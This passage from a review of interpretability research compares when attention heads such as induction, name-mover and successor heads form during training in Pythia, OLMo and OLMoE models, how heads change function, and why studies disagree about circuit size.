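But runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. From about 10,000 updates onwards, κ was about 0.5. If each question had four equally popular answers, two runs would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Averages over many questions can therefore be stable even when the result on any single question depends heavily on the seed.

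### How far the findings conflict

The disagreement about size comes partly from which models each study compared. Two of the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues tested, 14 and 31 million parameters, are smaller than any that Tigges and colleagues examined. On gendered pronouns, greater-than and IOI, learning speed levelled off no later than 410 million parameters, the largest size that Baherwani and colleagues tested. Most of their comparisons therefore involve sizes at which larger models should learn faster according to both studies.

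Heads appeared at similar times in models as small as 14 million parameters, while abilities did not. The difference in what the studies measured matters more here than the range of sizes, which does not explain this contrast. A head's score starts to rise as soon as the head begins to work, but accuracy rises only when the correct token ranks above every other token in the vocabulary. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a token can climb from last place to second without any change in accuracy. To count as correct in the IOI sentence, "Mary" has to rank above plausible words such as "the" and "her" as well as "John", whereas Tigges and colleagues compared only the two names. This could be why Baherwani and colleagues found that most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small lacked an ability that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia-160M.

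Suppose the heads begin to form at 2 billion tokens in both a small and a large model, but grow more slowly and end up weaker in the small one. The small model will then make the correct prediction later, or never. Trott's results fit this account, since attention to the preceding token rose more steeply and peaked higher in larger models.

The tasks provide further support, because copying the string of numbers and completing "atten" with "tion" both seem to need an induction head, yet the second ability appeared much earlier. When Baherwani and colleagues trained new 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of web text, in-context repetition appeared but copying did not. They suggest the change of training data may be the reason. If two abilities that need the same type of head appear at such different times, neither time can simply be when that head formed.

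This account does not easily explain one result. Aoyama and colleagues also dated the rise in accuracy on repeated random tokens, and again found no significant effect of model size. But they averaged over many predictions and included no models with fewer than 50 million parameters. Their 95% confidence interval would also be consistent with accuracy rising nearly twice as early at 410 million parameters as at 14 million.

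Tigges and colleagues, like Olsson and colleagues, had one run per model size, so chance could have created or hidden differences between sizes. But where researchers have scored heads in several runs, the timing has varied little. This holds for the heads that attend to the preceding token and for induction heads in the small models that Aoyama and colleagues trained. For successor, copy-suppression and name-mover heads, the evidence on timing comes from single runs. Chance could matter more for name-mover heads, because the ability to do IOI varied a lot between seeds.

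In the copying example, a head began to attend to the preceding token only when the ability appeared, apparently late in training. Trott found strong attention to the preceding token in every 410-million-parameter run at around 1,000 updates. The model probably had other heads of this type long before the ability appeared, and the patching experiment does not explain why they were not enough to copy this string. They may also attend differently to strings of numbers than to the stories Trott used.

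Baherwani and colleagues speculate that a model learns separately how to copy and when to apply copying to a particular text. They found that the same model learned to copy different strings at different times, although it used many of the same heads. On average, two strings shared 6 of their 16 most important heads, compared with one or two expected by chance, but in one run they shared only two. Calculating prefix-matching scores for all fifty runs, at the checkpoints where the abilities were measured, would show whether the models had working induction heads before they could copy.

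Starting weights can also change the timing, even when the batch size, context length and main training text stay the same. In the new 160-million-parameter models, Baherwani and colleagues compared ordinary random weights with weights first trained briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Models that started from the trained weights developed in-context repetition sooner, even counting the extra training. The comparison used only four seeds, and the ability to complete numbered lists did not consistently appear sooner. Still, the result suggests that the timing formula applies to models that start from random weights, as all the Pythia models do.

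There is less evidence for tasks with numbers. The numbered-list prompt is close to a test of incrementing, and larger models learned it sooner even though all the models trained on the same collection of text. That counts against the simplest version of the frequency explanation. But it is a single prompt, and Baherwani and colleagues did not calculate successor scores. The copying prompt does not isolate one type of head either, because "9" follows "8" both in the earlier string and in numerical order. None of the four tasks required a model to compare two numbers, so the evidence on when models of different sizes learn to do that still comes from the greater-than task, with one training run per size.

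## Whether the heads stay the same and whether the timing holds in other models

In Pythia, some heads lose the function they were labeled for and others take it up, so knowing when a type of head first appears is not enough to tell whether the same heads keep performing it. The timing measured in Pythia may also not hold for models with different training text and settings.

### Heads that change jobs in Pythia-160M

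Tigges and colleagues tracked up to five of the strongest heads of each type in Pythia-160M over all 300 billion training tokens. Head 4.6 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the main successor head, lost its function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 became a stronger successor head. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

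They suggest, but did not test, that this stability may come from self-repair, as when backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small compensate for the removal of the main ones. It is also unclear whether head 11.0 strengthened in response to the loss of head 5.9, or head 5.9 faded because head 11.0 had made it redundant.

They also compared whole circuits at different checkpoints using the Jaccard similarity:

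similarity = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

Circuits in the two smallest models fluctuated more over training than those in larger models. This may be partly because replacing one component changes a smaller share of a large circuit. Circuits gradually came to resemble their final form, but their components kept changing, and the gendered-pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

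### The same steps with different heads

If the heads change, the method that the model uses to solve the task might change too. Tigges and colleagues checked this for the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. For each of its three steps, they used path patching to calculate

share = effect of the heads with the expected function / effect of all heads that feed into the step

| Heads | What they act on | Share |
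|---|---|---|
| Name-mover and copy-suppression | The output | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition | Name-mover heads | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

They classified the heads again at each checkpoint, so a share could stay high even when different heads were responsible. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints in larger models. The shares did not shift dramatically in any model when individual heads changed function.

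This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but other changes are still possible. At the two earlier steps, nearly half of the effect could come from heads that fit none of the expected types. The test in the last row of the table is also weak, because the heads' scores only had to be above average.

### What becomes of heads that stop copying

Xu found similar turnover among induction heads in two ordinary transformers, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

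The test sequences had 256 tokens, mostly random, with a pair "A B" early on and a second "A" at the end. Xu measured each head's selectivity, which is its attention to B divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity was at least 50. A head at that threshold puts at most about a fifth of its attention on B.

The circuit at formation and the circuit at the end of training had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. For Pythia, the published figures imply that five heads passed the test at formation and three at the end, with two of the six distinct heads passing both times. In OLMo, the same similarity came only from heads joining the circuit, as none left. In OLMoE, the selectivity of the two most selective heads at formation fell from 165 to 3 for head 7.15 and from 156 to 1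 for head 6.1.

Some heads that lost the induction pattern became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. The others became duplicate-token heads. To find out whether these heads still mattered, Xu set their outputs to zero and measured the change in how often the model predicted B.

| Model | Heads removed | Change at formation (percentage points) | Change at the end (percentage points) |
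|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Three that became attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B | The final induction circuit | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE | All that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE | 6.1, which became a duplicate-token head | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE | 10.2, which became an attention sink | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE | Those that joined the circuit late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
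| OLMoE | 3.15, a duplicate-token head throughout | not given | −3.2 |

The former induction heads that had become attention sinks no longer contributed, while head 6.1 still did. At the end of training the models predicted B only 4 to 5% of the time, so a fall of 3.1 points is most of OLMoE's accuracy on this test.

Such low accuracy also makes the results fragile. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other random sets gave an average of 8%. Removing heads can evidently uncover an ability to copy that other heads were masking. Xu therefore compared each final result with four to eight random sets from the same layers. Only OLMoE had induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, so the difference between the two outcomes is based on very few heads.

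Xu explains the lasting effect of head 6.1 by treating duplicate detection as one step of induction. This resembles the second route to induction in GPT-2, but that route needs position vectors, which neither OLMoE nor Pythia has. The ablations show that duplicate-token heads matter for copying in OLMoE, but not how.

Some induction heads come to perform a more abstract function. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied function-vector heads, which represent the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of each word. To identify these heads, they shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly.

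In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step toward the more complex function. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is more divided.

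The timing was again similar across sizes. Induction heads appeared at around 1,000 updates (2.1 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at around 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints per model, so these timings are approximate, but they show that the shared timing in Pythia also holds for a type of head that develops much later.

Studies find different amounts of turnover depending on which heads and which stretch of training they examine. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that in OLMo-7B, the sets of heads specific to particular answers overlapped by only 0.2 between the last two checkpoints examined. In contrast, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that a 124-million-parameter model kept the same five induction heads when its training text changed from one collection of English web pages to another. Training on the second collection lasted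 only about 0.5 billion tokens, so it may have ended before any turnover could occur.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also shows that chance affects which heads come to perform a task. Six models with 51 million parameters, differing only in seed, all learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. One used four heads in its first layer, while the others mostly used heads in their last three layers. Removing the four heads reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four others from the same layer had no effect.

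### Dates from Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Shared timing within Pythia could be a result of the settings its models share, so dates from other families are valuable. Xu's dates for induction heads look quite different from one another:

| Model | Total training tokens | Tokens per update | First checkpoint examined | Induction heads reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 2.1 million | 2.1 million tokens | At about 6 billion tokens |
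| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | 2.1 million | 2 billion tokens | At 10 or 23 billion tokens, depending on the criterion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | 4.2 million | 20 billion tokens | By 20 billion tokens |

Much of the difference comes from which checkpoints were examined. For Pythia, Xu's main comparison includes no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. But in a separate check of background noise in the scores, Xu examined the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the most selective head already scored 125. At least one induction head had therefore passed the threshold of 50 by then, which agrees with the date from Tigges and colleagues. The figure for OLMoE is only an upper limit, because at least five heads had already passed the threshold at the first available checkpoint.

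The criterion makes a large difference for OLMo. Two of its three final induction heads had passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens, but the later date is the first checkpoint where three heads of any kind had passed. Requiring three heads is strict for a model that ends training with only three. It is less strict for Pythia, where five heads passed at once and three are only part of the early circuit.

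The timings are also not fully consistent. One table shows a final induction head passing at 2 billion tokens in OLMo and at 0.5 billion in Pythia, both earlier than when Xu says the function appeared.

Batch size and context length probably explain little of the remaining gap. If all three models used contexts of 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the timing formula predicts that growth starts at about 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia and OLMo, and at 1.1 to 1.3 billion for OLMoE. The predicted starts for OLMo and OLMoE come before those models' first checkpoints, so these data can't be used to test the formula either.

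Training text could have some effect. Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a collection of web text, while Pythia was trained on the Pile. If DCLM is less repetitive, as Aoyama and colleagues found for the web text they used, induction heads might grow more slowly in OLMo and OLMoE. But the families differ in other ways too, so comparing three finished models cannot isolate the effect of the text.

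Induction heads could have formed at nearly the same token count in all three models, or after roughly ten times as many tokens in OLMoE as in Pythia. Comparing percentages of training would not show which is true. Two thirds of Pythia's final induction circuit was in place after 2% of training, compared with 0.3% for OLMo, mainly because OLMo trained on ten times as much text.

Even within one model, the choice of measure can move the date. Xu also calculated each head's participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its output varies across the test sequences:

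participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction i. A head that writes the same thing for every sequence has a participation ratio of about 1. In Pythia 1B's head 4.4, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but selectivity for induction was still only 3.9 at 1.07 billion. The head's output began to vary with the text before the head began to copy. The participation ratio rises for many kinds of specialised head, so it cannot by itself show when induction develops.

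Other types of head give clearer evidence that timing can differ between models. Attention sinks first made up at least 10% of heads at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 41 billion in OLMoE and 264 billion in OLMo. Missing early checkpoints cannot explain why OLMo was so late, since sinks were only 7% of its heads at 117 billion tokens. The share in OLMo then rose to 70% by the next checkpoint examined, whereas in OLMoE it rose gradually.

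Some heads that retrieve information from a text also develop very late. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that an OLMo-2 model had about 100 of them until it had trained on 2,014 billion tokens, after which the number rose about 3.5-fold. Pythia needs roughly a thousandth as much text to develop induction heads. The count comes from one training run, and the jump may depend on its data or learning rate. Still, the result shows that other heads that look back through a text need not develop as early as induction heads.

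### The same task can depend on different heads

Even if a type of head appears at the same point in every family, it may not support the same abilities. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed groups of heads from the same three models at the end of training. The groups that mattered most for each task were:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
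| IOI | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name-mover heads (−18) |
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the start year (−69) | No group (at most −1) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Continuing a series | Heads that attend to the latest item (−38) | Heads that attend to the latest item (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. All three models were almost perfect on the greater-than task, so models that perform similarly can depend quite differently on their heads.

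In Pythia, removing five heads with a name-mover attention pattern raised accuracy on IOI by 7 points, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the increase may be noise. Xu also selected the five heads only by their attention to "Mary" and did not check what they wrote, so they could include heads that lower the logit of "Mary" instead of copying the name.

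Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small are another likely reason. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition groups together, Pythia's accuracy fell from 90% to 38% and its logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so on average it favoured "John". Tigges and colleagues measured how much heads contribute directly to the output, and a head can contribute a lot even if other heads could replace it.

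Removing heads can also affect a model without changing its accuracy much. In OLMo, removing the five heads that attend most to the start year hardly changed accuracy on the greater-than task, but it reduced the gap between the average logits of valid and invalid years from 5 to about 3.

The results for series are weak evidence about successor heads as Gould and colleagues defined them, because Xu chose heads that attend to the latest item without testing whether they make the next item more likely. In OLMo, all five of these heads were in the first layer, where removing five random heads also lowered the score by 58 points.

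### Why studies disagree about the size of a circuit

Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. With so few models, only the greater-than correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level, but all four are positive.

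*Spectral Probe-Circuits* appears to disagree, with induction circuits of only 3 to 11 heads in models from 124 million parameters to OLMoE's 7 billion. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that a model's attention design matters more than its size. The three studies count different things:

| Study | What counts as the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Heads and MLP layers in the smallest circuit found that keeps 80% of performance | Grows with model size |
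| Xu | Heads whose selectivity for induction is at least 50 | 3 to 11 heads |
| Venkatesh | Heads removed, one after another, before 80% of performance is lost | 22 to 28 for induction in Pythia, 2 to 6 in Qwen2.5 |

The number of heads a model needs to perform a task can be very different from the number a researcher must remove to destroy that performance. If three heads can each do the task alone, the model needs only one of them, but the researcher must remove all three. If the three heads work in sequence, the model needs all three, and removing any one destroys performance.

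Xu's count of heads also depends on the selectivity threshold. In Pythia 1B, 3 heads have a selectivity of at least 50, 6 of at least 30 and 11 of at least 10. Removing the three most selective heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing all eleven reduced it to zero. In OLMo, two very selective heads accounted for nearly all of the effect.

A larger model can also have fewer heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, while Pythia 1B has only 128. Their induction circuits contain 11 and 3 heads, or 2.9% and 2.3% of the total. Xu concludes that circuits grow more slowly than the total number of heads, but in these two models, circuit size is closer to a roughly constant share of the heads than to a fixed number.

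Venkatesh compared Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters lost 80% of its performance on induction after 22 ablations, and the one with 6.9 billion after 28. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters lost as much after 2, 6 and 6 ablations. For IOI, the same loss took between two and five ablations in Pythia models and one in Qwen2.5 models.

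The difference between families is much larger than the difference between sizes within each family, but an ablation may not remove the same amount from both families. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twelve heads per layer, which share only two sets of values. If an ablation sets one of these sets to zero, as Venkatesh's explanation implies, it disables six heads at once.

General damage could also explain part of the IOI result. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head was in the first layer, where Xu found that removing even random heads can be very destructive. Venkatesh used a random head from a middle layer as the control, but other heads from the first layer would have been a better comparison.

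Some of the Pythia measurements are also puzzling. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, whereas Xu reduced that model's induction accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05% by removing two heads. On IOI, Venkatesh reports a logit difference of 0.41 for Pythia-1.4B, about a tenth of the value Xu found in the smaller Pythia 1B. Differences in the test sentences or method may have affected the counts.

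Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so the comparison cannot show that attention design is the cause. Testing that would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The results are also consistent with circuits growing with model size. For induction, the larger Pythia model needed more ablations than the smaller one, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models needed more than the smallest.
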